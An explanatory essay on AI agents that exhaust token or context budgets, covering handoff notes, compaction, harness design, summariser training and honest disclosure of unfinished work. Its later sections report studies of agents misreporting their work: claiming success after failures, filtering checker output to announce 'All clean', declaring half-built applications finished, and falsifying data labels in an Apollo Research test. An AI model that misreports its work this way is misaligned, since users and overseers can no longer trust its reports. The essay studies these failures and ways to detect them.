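> I was renaming `get_rent` to `get_monthly_rent` in 13 files, without changing what the program does, and stopped because my token budget had nearly run out. I finished `rent.py`, `invoices.py`, `receipts.py`, `arrears.py` and `deposits.py`. `leases.py`, `letters.py`, `reports.py`, `search.py`, `export.py`, `reminders.py`, `refunds.py` and `admin.py` still use the old name. `rent.py` accepts both names for now, because removing `get_rent` would break those eight files. `export.py` also has `get_rent` as a column heading, which should stay as it is. All 48 tests passed after my last edit, but no test covers `letters.py`. The remaining steps are to edit the eight files, remove the old name from `rent.py` and run the tests again.

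A bad one might read:

> Renamed `get_rent` to `get_monthly_rent` and updated most of the files. Tests look good. Just some cleanup left.

"Most" is wrong for five files out of 13, and the next agent would have to search for the other eight. It also couldn't tell whether the tests ran before or after the last edit. The word "cleanup" could do the most harm, because an agent that finds the old name still in `rent.py` may well delete it as a leftover, which would break those eight files, which still use it.

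The good note takes a few hundred tokens, a fraction of what it takes to edit one file.

### Working in sessions

The same problem occurs in larger projects. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* reports that when Opus 4.5 had to build a web application, such as a copy of claude.ai, over many context windows, it tended to attempt the whole application at once. It then ran out of context partway through a feature, which it left undocumented. The next session had to guess what had happened and spent a lot of time getting the application to run again. Later in a project, a session would sometimes see that much of the application existed and declare the job finished.

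In Anthropic's solution, the agent uses its first session to prepare for later ones. It writes a setup script, starts a progress file and saves a first snapshot in Git. It also writes a list of features, more than 200 in the claude.ai example, with steps for testing each one, and marks them all as failing. In later sessions, the agent makes incremental progress and has to leave the code in what Anthropic calls a "clean state", with no major bugs and nothing a developer would have to tidy up before adding a feature. The list is in JSON because Anthropic's team found that its models were less likely to overwrite it, according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference site.

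Marking everything as failing also means that if a session stops before it updates the list, the next session may redo a feature but won't skip one.

An agent that writes its notes only at the end needs to know when the end is coming. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a feature that reduces this need by letting Claude keep files outside the context window. When a developer turns it on, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction headed "ASSUME INTERRUPTION", which tells Claude that its context might be reset at any moment and that it could lose any unrecorded progress. Anthropic also advises marking a software feature complete only after testing it from end to end.

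Regular updates use few tokens. In the rename, adding a 200-token update after each 3,000-token edit would raise the total by about 7 percent. An agent that stopped without warning would then leave at most one file's work unrecorded.

### What gets lost when a harness makes room

Each way of making room in a full context window can lose something different.

| Method | What the agent still has | What it can lose |
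|---|---|---|
| Clearing old tool results | A record of its calls and the latest results | Results it can't get again |
| Compaction | A summary of the conversation | Exact details, and anything that seemed unimportant |
| Memory files | Whatever it wrote down | Whatever it didn't, or changes since the last update |
| Fresh session | The handoff note and the project's files | Reasons and failed attempts missing from the note |

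Clearing old tool results is the mildest method. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the default is to start once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens and replace all but the three most recent tool results with placeholder text. An agent can usually read a file again, but if it has edited the program since a test failed, rerunning the test may not reproduce the old error message. When the memory tool is on, Claude gets a warning to save what it needs before the clearing starts.

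Compaction removes much more. In Anthropic's example, it shrinks a conversation approaching 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. The default prompt asks for the task, its current state, discoveries, next steps, preferences or promises to preserve, and which approaches failed and why, so the next session doesn't repeat them. These headings would suit almost any handoff note. Anthropic considers compaction less suitable for tasks that need precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables, so the list of 13 files should be in its own file, not just in the summary.

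It is hard to know in advance which details will matter. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends starting with a summary prompt that captures everything relevant, then trimming what turns out to be unnecessary. Developers can also keep the last few turns word for word, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains.

A readable note lets a person correct a mistake before the next session builds on it. People may not be able to check what a summary kept. OpenAI returns its compacted history in encrypted form and calls it "opaque". slhck.info (2026), a developer's blog, describes replacing Claude's built-in compaction with explicit handoffs because the developer couldn't see what compaction had kept, including which assumptions.

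Anthropic also logs every event from its hosted agents and stores the log outside the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one can resume from the last event. An agent can reread what led up to a particular step, though it still has to identify when it needs those details.

Some evidence suggests that these tools help. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that clearing old results improved performance on an internal search test by 29 percent, and by 39 percent when combined with memory files. It doesn't give the underlying scores.

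### Training a model to write better summaries

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, tested what a good summary needs to contain, using long reasoning traces rather than agents. Each time a model had about 4,096 tokens of recent reasoning in its context, they kept the last 128 tokens and had a second model replace the rest with a summary of at most 512 tokens. The first model then continued as if the summary were its own reasoning.

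They trained only the summariser, without using any correct answers. A good summary, on their approach, is one that leads the reasoning model to continue as it would have with the full trace. For each training question, they sampled eight continuations from the full trace. They then measured how probable each token in those continuations was under three conditions: with the full trace (*p*_full), with the summary and the last 128 tokens (*p*_sum), and with only a few hundred tokens from the end of the trace (*p*_end). Each token received a loss and a weight:

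loss = min(0, ln(*p*_sum / *p*_full))

weight = max(0, ln(*p*_full / *p*_end))

The reward is the weighted average of the losses, so the best possible reward is zero. Suppose the next token is a number from early in the trace, and its probability is 80 percent given the full trace, 60 percent given the summary and 5 percent given only the end of the trace. Its loss is −0.29 and its weight is 2.8. A token that the end of the trace predicts just as well as the full trace has a weight of zero. Without the weights, the summariser would do best by copying the last few lines. Cao and Xie also subtracted a penalty when a summary reached its length limit.

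Their simplest test gave a small distilled R1 model 64 unrelated multiplication problems in one prompt. Here they cut the trace every 2,048 tokens.

| What the model kept at each cut | Problems right |
|---|---|
| Everything, with no cuts | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
| An untrained summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A trained summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| A rule-written progress statement and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

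The progress statement listed only which problems the model had finished and which one it was working on, yet it worked better than every summary. Trained summarisers included the finished problems 90.0 percent of the time, compared with 51.8 percent for untrained ones. In one run, the untrained summariser restated the current problem as though it were the entire task. The model solved that problem and stopped, much as Claude did in the sessions where it declared a half-built application finished.

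On harder tasks, a poor summary could be worse than none. With 32,000 tokens for reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 45.2 percent of Futoshiki puzzles (a number puzzle like sudoku) without summaries, 34.2 percent with untrained summaries and 46.1 percent with trained ones. On the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the figures were 53.4, 59.6 and 61.1 percent, in the same order. With 128,000 tokens, trained summaries beat uninterrupted reasoning by about 10 points on AIME. But across all the maths problems at that budget, the same model did just as well with untrained summaries as with trained ones, perhaps because it had enough tokens to work out again what the untrained ones left out.

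Making summaries shorter did not by itself improve results. When Cao and Xie trained a smaller summariser only to stay within its length limit, its typical summary shrank to 139 tokens and AIME accuracy fell from 55.3 percent to 48.1 percent. Training with the full reward instead raised accuracy to 59.3 percent.

The comparisons leave out the tokens used to write summaries, which could add about 4,000 to a budget of 32,000. The models were also small and had no tools, so the results don't show how well a trained summariser would track half-edited files.

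A summary can also preserve a mistake. Cao and Xie compared their method with one that makes several complete attempts and carries notes from each to the next. On Futoshiki, the notes sometimes included a wrong conclusion that a puzzle had no solution, and later attempts repeated it. A handoff note should give the evidence for a conclusion like this so the next agent can check it.

### Who should end the run?

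The model can better judge which edits belong together, but the harness has the exact token count and can still act after the model has stopped. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) left the model to handle the end of the task. Each agent received a file of between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, such as product listings, and had to write an answer for every item to one output file. It had ten hours and five million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached input tokens a tenth. This budget was far too small to ask a large model about each item, so the agent had to build something that needed fewer tokens, such as a short program or a small trained model.

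The agents could check their remaining budget at any time, and the prompt included a warning that the harness would stop them at the limit. But 21 of the 60 runs hit the token limit, and eight of those had no output file. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another. The budget ran out soon afterwards. A separate cap on the script could have prevented this.

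Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the limit. In the original tests, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what the same model achieves when asked about items one at a time, and with the repeats included, 47 did. In at least 27 of the original 48, the agent chose to stop, so a lack of tokens doesn't explain those low scores. In one run it chose to end, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saw the first 49 lines of a file, ignored a notice that there were more, and answered 49 items out of millions with nearly all its tokens unused.

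The limit had mattered a great deal for some agents, though. On a test of detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Opus 5's average rose from 0.713 to 0.929. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for extracting product details more than doubled, to 0.386.

The eight runs with no output file were avoidable. An agent could begin by writing a crude answer for every item, perhaps from a simple keyword rule, and replace the file whenever it had something better. Like Dean and Boddy's anytime algorithms, it would then have a complete result whenever the budget ran out. It should write each new version to a separate file before replacing the old one, because an interruption while overwriting could leave half a file.

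In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) instead gave the harness control of the ending. Their agents answered questions that take several searches of Wikipedia. The harness kept a tree of partial attempts, and the model scored each branch by how much its latest step had added. The harness then picked a branch to extend at random, with probability proportional to its score raised to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the fraction of tokens or searches left, whichever is lower. A branch scoring 0.8 is therefore twice as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.4 when the full budget remains, and 16 times as likely when a quarter remains.

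If no branch has an answer when the searches run out or the remaining tokens fall below a set threshold, the harness stops the search. It then takes the unfinished branch with the highest score and prompts the model to answer from the evidence gathered there. The threshold reserves tokens that the model can use only for this answer.

With Li and colleagues' method and a budget of five searches and 2,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8 percent of questions exactly right on average, compared with 19.4 percent when it voted among independent attempts. Voting needed four times the budget to reach 33.4 percent. When Li and colleagues tested parts of the method separately, choosing branches by remaining budget raised the average from 30.9 to 38.8 percent at a middle budget. They didn't test the forced answer by itself, so its share of the gain isn't known.

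A forced answer suits this task because abandoning a search leaves nothing to repair. An agent that edits files would need a separate copy of the project for each branch, and telling it to answer at once won't complete eight unfinished files. Here the harness could first tell the agent to start nothing new, then allow only tests and saving as the limit gets closer. When the agent stops, the harness could set any unfinished edits aside and restore the last snapshot that passed its tests. Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, already does something similar as the context window fills. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, by default it summarises when the window is 90 percent full, and it warns the model to save its notes first if the model has a memory tool.

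The agent also needs to know what will happen when it reaches the token limit. A 2025 prompting guide from Anthropic suggests instructing Claude to save its progress before the context window refreshes and not to "stop tasks early due to token budget concerns." That is good advice when a new window will follow. If the harness will end the run instead, the same instruction encourages the agent to start another change when it should be writing its handoff note.

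## When is unfinished work presented dishonestly?

A user who receives unfinished work that looks finished usually can't tell how that happened. If the tenants' advice service asks an agent for a program that calculates late fees, and the program gets partial payments wrong, any of these five explanations could be true.

| Case | What happened | Is it deception? | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
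| Unforeseen cut | The interface stopped the model before it could write the rule for partial payments or mention the gap | No | The stop reason shows a cut, and nothing in the model's context mentioned the limit |
| Mistaken belief | The model thinks the rule works | No, though it may be careless | Nothing the model had seen showed the fault, or it misread what it saw |
| Bare guess | The model didn't know which rule the service uses, and picked one without saying so | Only if it recognised its own doubt | The trace weighs two rules, or repeated runs pick different ones |
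| Silent omission | The model skipped the rule and didn't mention it | Yes, if it chose to leave this out | The trace shows the decision to skip, and the model had room for a sentence about it |
| Known falsehood | The model reports that the rule works, knowing that it doesn't | Yes | The model had read, and understood, a result that contradicts its report |

In this table, a model is deceptive if it had the information that would correct the user's impression and chose not to give it. An honest mistake can do a tenant just as much harm, but better checking can fix it. More checks may not stop a model from knowingly misreporting its work.

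### Placeholders, tests and half-finished derivations

An agent that is short of tokens may write a function containing only the comment "TODO: partial payments". This is fine if the agent's report mentions the gap. A placeholder that always returns a fee of £25 is riskier, because the program runs and a test that only checks for a number will pass. To judge the report, an investigator needs to know what was in the agent's context when it wrote it. If the placeholder was still there and the report says that partial payments work, the agent had the information to avoid that false statement. If compaction had already replaced the record of that step with "late fees done", the agent probably believed the summary.

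A claim that the tests passed is easier to check, because the harness logs every command. The log may show that no test ran, in which case the claim is hard to explain as a misread result. More often a test ran but doesn't support the claim. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing "Checked", and announced "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The agent may have filtered the output only to save space, but doing so removed the part that could have contradicted its claim.

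A half-finished derivation is harder to judge. Suppose the software closes a trace just after the model has written that the answer is 12 or 24, and the model answers "24". If a tester samples several forced answers from the same trace and they split between 12 and 24, the single confident answer overstated what the model had worked out. That still isn't deception if the developer asked for a number alone, because the model had no way to express doubt in that format. But models often leave out their doubts even when they can choose their wording. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline questions that have no good answer, found that distilled R1 models often gave a confident final answer even when their reasoning contained caveats.

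The reasoning trace is useful evidence, but a clean trace doesn't prove honesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Asking the model afterwards also has limits, because a model that lied, like one that made a mistake, may admit it only when shown the record.

Changing the stakes can help distinguish deliberate falsification from a slip of attention. The card includes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo then ran the task 20,000 more times with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would do. Astra falsified labels in none of these runs, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate. Slips of attention might also become rarer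 when a prompt stresses accuracy, but a drop to zero suggests that the model had some control over what it was doing. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims.

### How often are completion reports false?

Published rates run from almost never to almost always, mostly because researchers count different things.

Yang and colleagues took one report from each of several hundred real coding sessions and checked its claims against the record of what the agent did. They call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes further than the record supports, so an unfaithful claim isn't necessarily a lie. They also studied 339 claims that came to light because a user objected and the agent conceded. In 69 percent of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed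 the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong copy of the project, and found out only when the user asked why the original request still showed conflicts.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined only failed runs. In the customer-service runs, a program searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" and checked them against the database. The share of failures in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose traces tended to contain arguments that the action must have worked rather than checks of whether it had. In a second set of runs, older models such as GPT-4o operated simulated personal apps and recorded "success" or "fail" in a status field.

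*Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience of a tool was out of date. Many used the tool in the old way, didn't look at the result, and reported success. This is close to a pure case of mistaken belief. In one set of 350 runs, 184 used the old method and never read back what they had written, and 183 of those failed. Another 97 also began with the old method but read back what they had written, and 94 succeeded.

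*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) planted a tempting shortcut in each of several small coding tasks, then compared the actions of 14 combinations of model and software with their statements.

| Test | What counts as false | Result | Budget pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A report with at least one unfaithful claim | 37% of 435 reports | Not varied |
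| Advani, customer service | A failed run that ends with a claim of success | 36% of 1,730 failures | Not varied |
| Advani, personal apps | A failed run marked "success" | 76% of 1,879 failures with a status | Not varied, and runs that stopped without a status left out |
| *Experience Rot* | A failed run whose last message sounds complete | 347 of 348 failures | A step limit, but runs that hit it count as making no claim |
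| *Low-Cost Assays* | Taking the shortcut and reporting the job as done | None in 12 runs for most combinations | Not varied |

None of these rates compares a short budget with an ample one, and two of them exclude the runs most like an exhausted budget. Advani excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped mid-task without recording a status. If all of those had counted as failures with no claim, the rate for personal apps would have been about 29 percent instead of 76. So an agent stopped abruptly by a limit may make fewer false claims than one that finishes, because it makes no claims at all. It is still unknown whether an agent that sees its budget shrinking makes more false claims. Anthropic's finding about the "desperate" representation gives a reason to suspect that it does, but that study didn't vary the budget either.

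System cards suggest that newer models misreport less. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to tempt a model into falsely reporting finished work, checks or tool access, and GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests at maximum reasoning effort and without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so the results don't show how often users would see it. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that 4.6 percent of code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that, according to the same card, Anthropic reviewed 886 internal sessions and still found the model skipping checks that took almost no effort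 and presenting guesses as facts.

Admissions of unfinished work seem far more reliable than claims of completion. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted nine of the builders' final reports, and all nine claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though with so few reports, the true error rate for such admissions could still be as high as 13 percent.

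### Training a model to confess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to get models to admit shortcomings more often. After GPT-5 Thinking had answered, they asked it for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, states whether its answer complied with each, and mentions any doubts. During training, the reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that took a shortcut could therefore keep any reward it got for the answer and gain more by admitting the shortcut.

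Researchers tested a model in situations designed to provoke made-up facts, ignored instructions, scheming and cheating on tests. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. If it had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, that would mean it failed to confess in more than a fifth of those. Training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly, since the model often confessed honestly without it.

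A confession can't reveal a fault the model hasn't noticed, so it misses false claims the model believes, which are probably the most common problem in real coding reports. It also comes after the answer, so it doesn't prevent the shortcut, and it helps the user only if the software passes it on. These tests didn't examine models running short of tokens. But because the confession is a separate reply, a developer could give it its own token budget and request it even after a cap has cut off the answer.

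### Does cutting the reasoning short make a model overconfident?

To guess honestly, a model needs an accurate sense of how likely its guess is to be right. In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) forced two models, a distilled R1 and s1, to answer the 30 problems of AIME 2024 after 500 to 8,000 tokens of reasoning. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. As the budget grew, the distilled R1 model became more confident in its right answers, even as it solved additional problems. Low confidence on a short budget therefore often meant that the model hadn't finished.

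A model forced to answer before it finishes reasoning may be nearly as accurate as one that finishes, but its stated confidence seems to be much less reliable. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, cut traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a stated probability each time. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the trace went on. With its full trace, a 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model answered 72.7 percent of one set of trivia questions correctly, and its stated confidence was off by about 4 percentage points on average. With no reasoning, it still got 69.7 percent right, but its confidence was off by 15 points.

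These were factual questions, where reasoning adds little accuracy. On harder questions, the answers also get worse. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, cut seven models off after 1,500 tokens on difficult multiple-choice questions. When a model had not finished by then, its forced answer was right 56 percent of the time.

Yoon and colleagues found that prolonging a finished trace by adding "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration, and even with full traces their models rarely stated a confidence below 55 percent. Two papers report that longer reasoning makes models overconfident, but neither provides much evidence about forced answers. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess how confident climate scientists were in statements from UN climate reports. With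 larger thinking budgets, it increasingly overestimated the scientists' confidence. But a model could be bad at judging other people's certainty and still judge its own answers well.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested mainly one small model on 47 trick questions. They report that its calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.015 as reasoning grew, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. They also report that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. These results can't both be true, because by their definition the calibration error is always at least as large as that gap.

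### Does it help to let the model decline?

Jurayj and colleagues let their models abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold, and scored the results under three sets of odds. Under all three, a right answer scored 1 and an abstention scored 0.

| Odds | Wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | 0 | above 0 |
| Jeopardy | −1 | above 50% |
| High stakes | −20 | above 95% |

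Abstaining never helps under exam odds, but under Jeopardy odds a threshold of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores. The two models did about equally well when they had to answer everything, as in ordinary accuracy tests, but with the threshold and a large budget the distilled R1 model did much better than s1.

With a high threshold and few tokens, the models gave few answers, but those were very accurate. With more tokens, they gave more answers, some of them wrong. A model that abstains on a short budget may therefore need more tokens to answer, and a developer can respond by raising the limit.

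Abstaining can also save tokens if the model gives up in the middle of its reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that uses the model's internal activity to estimate its chance of eventually being right. The software stops the reasoning once that estimate falls below the value the developer has assigned to abstaining. On olympiad maths, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model got 16 percent right when it answered everything. When the method made it abstain on 90 percent of problems, 64 percent of its remaining answers were right. Out of 100 problems, that is about six right and four wrong, compared with 16 right and 84 wrong. Someone who can easily check answers would prefer all 100, but someone who will act on them unchecked is much better off with the ten.

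Reasoning models tend to answer questions they should decline. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that they were less accurate at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others, while ordinary instruction-tuned models showed the reverse. They also wrote long traces on questions they should have declined. Rewarding efficient reasoning made them better at declining. Training a model to state its confidence can also help. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that this reduced overconfident errors without making the reasoning less accurate. A model trained in these ways might handle a short budget better, but that needs to be tested separately.

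### What disclosure costs

A model with few tokens left can still disclose unfinished work, because a useful note is short. "I checked clauses 1 to 6 of 12 before my token budget ran out" takes about 20 tokens, or 4 percent of the 500 that the model had left for the complicated lease. Correcting a false claim can take many more. When users challenged one in the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, sorting it out typically took three more messages from the user and about 5,300 tokens of output from the agent. Some of those tokens went to finishing the work, which a note wouldn't have avoided. A short note also doesn't help if the model can't predict when it will be cut off. If it opens by saying that it will cover six clauses and is cut off after clause 4, the note is wrong.

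Another objection is that notes about unfinished work clutter replies, and readers soon skip a warning that appears every time. A note is more useful when it names the gap. A tenant who reads "I did not check clauses 7 to 12, which include the deposit" knows which clauses still need checking, whereas "This answer may be incomplete" is true of almost any answer. A model could mention a gap only when knowing about it would change what the reader does. But the model has to judge this, and a model that is rushing may decide that an awkward gap doesn't matter.

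When a program reads the reply, the developer can provide separate status fields so that a note doesn't break the format. But a status field can be false too. In the personal-app runs that Advani studied, the status was a field in a database, and two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result. The harness should therefore fill in everything it can observe itself.

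| Field | Who fills it in |
|---|---|
| Whether a limit cut off the trace or the answer | Harness |
| Tokens used and tokens left | Harness |
| Which tests ran, on which version, and the results | Harness |
| What is missing and what depends on it | Model |
| How likely the answer is to be right | Model |

This arrangement detects when output was cut off unexpectedly or a test wasn't run, without relying on the model's honesty. It can't show whether the advice on a clause is any good, and it doesn't help if the receiving program ignores the fields.

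The hardest objection is that "I ran out of tokens" could become a routine excuse, especially if training rewards admissions. The harness can check the excuse against the number of tokens left. If 60 percent of the budget remains, the excuse is false. It may still be sincere, since Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early because it underestimated its remaining space. Either way, the harness can reject the excuse and tell the agent to continue.

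Checking whether the rest of a note is accurate takes more work, and asking another model whether the run succeeded is unreliable. Advani tried five models as judges, and none could separate false successes from real ones much better than chance, because confident closing language swayed them. A simple word-frequency classifier did better. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for review, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, though half its flags were false alarms.

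Comparing each claim with the record works better. Yang and colleagues built a checker that does this, using GPT-6 Astra and a list of common discrepancies. It found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they just asked Astra to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent. But the checker uses tokens of its own, and it can only judge claims that the record can settle. For a lease review, the record can show which pages the agent opened but not how carefully it read them.
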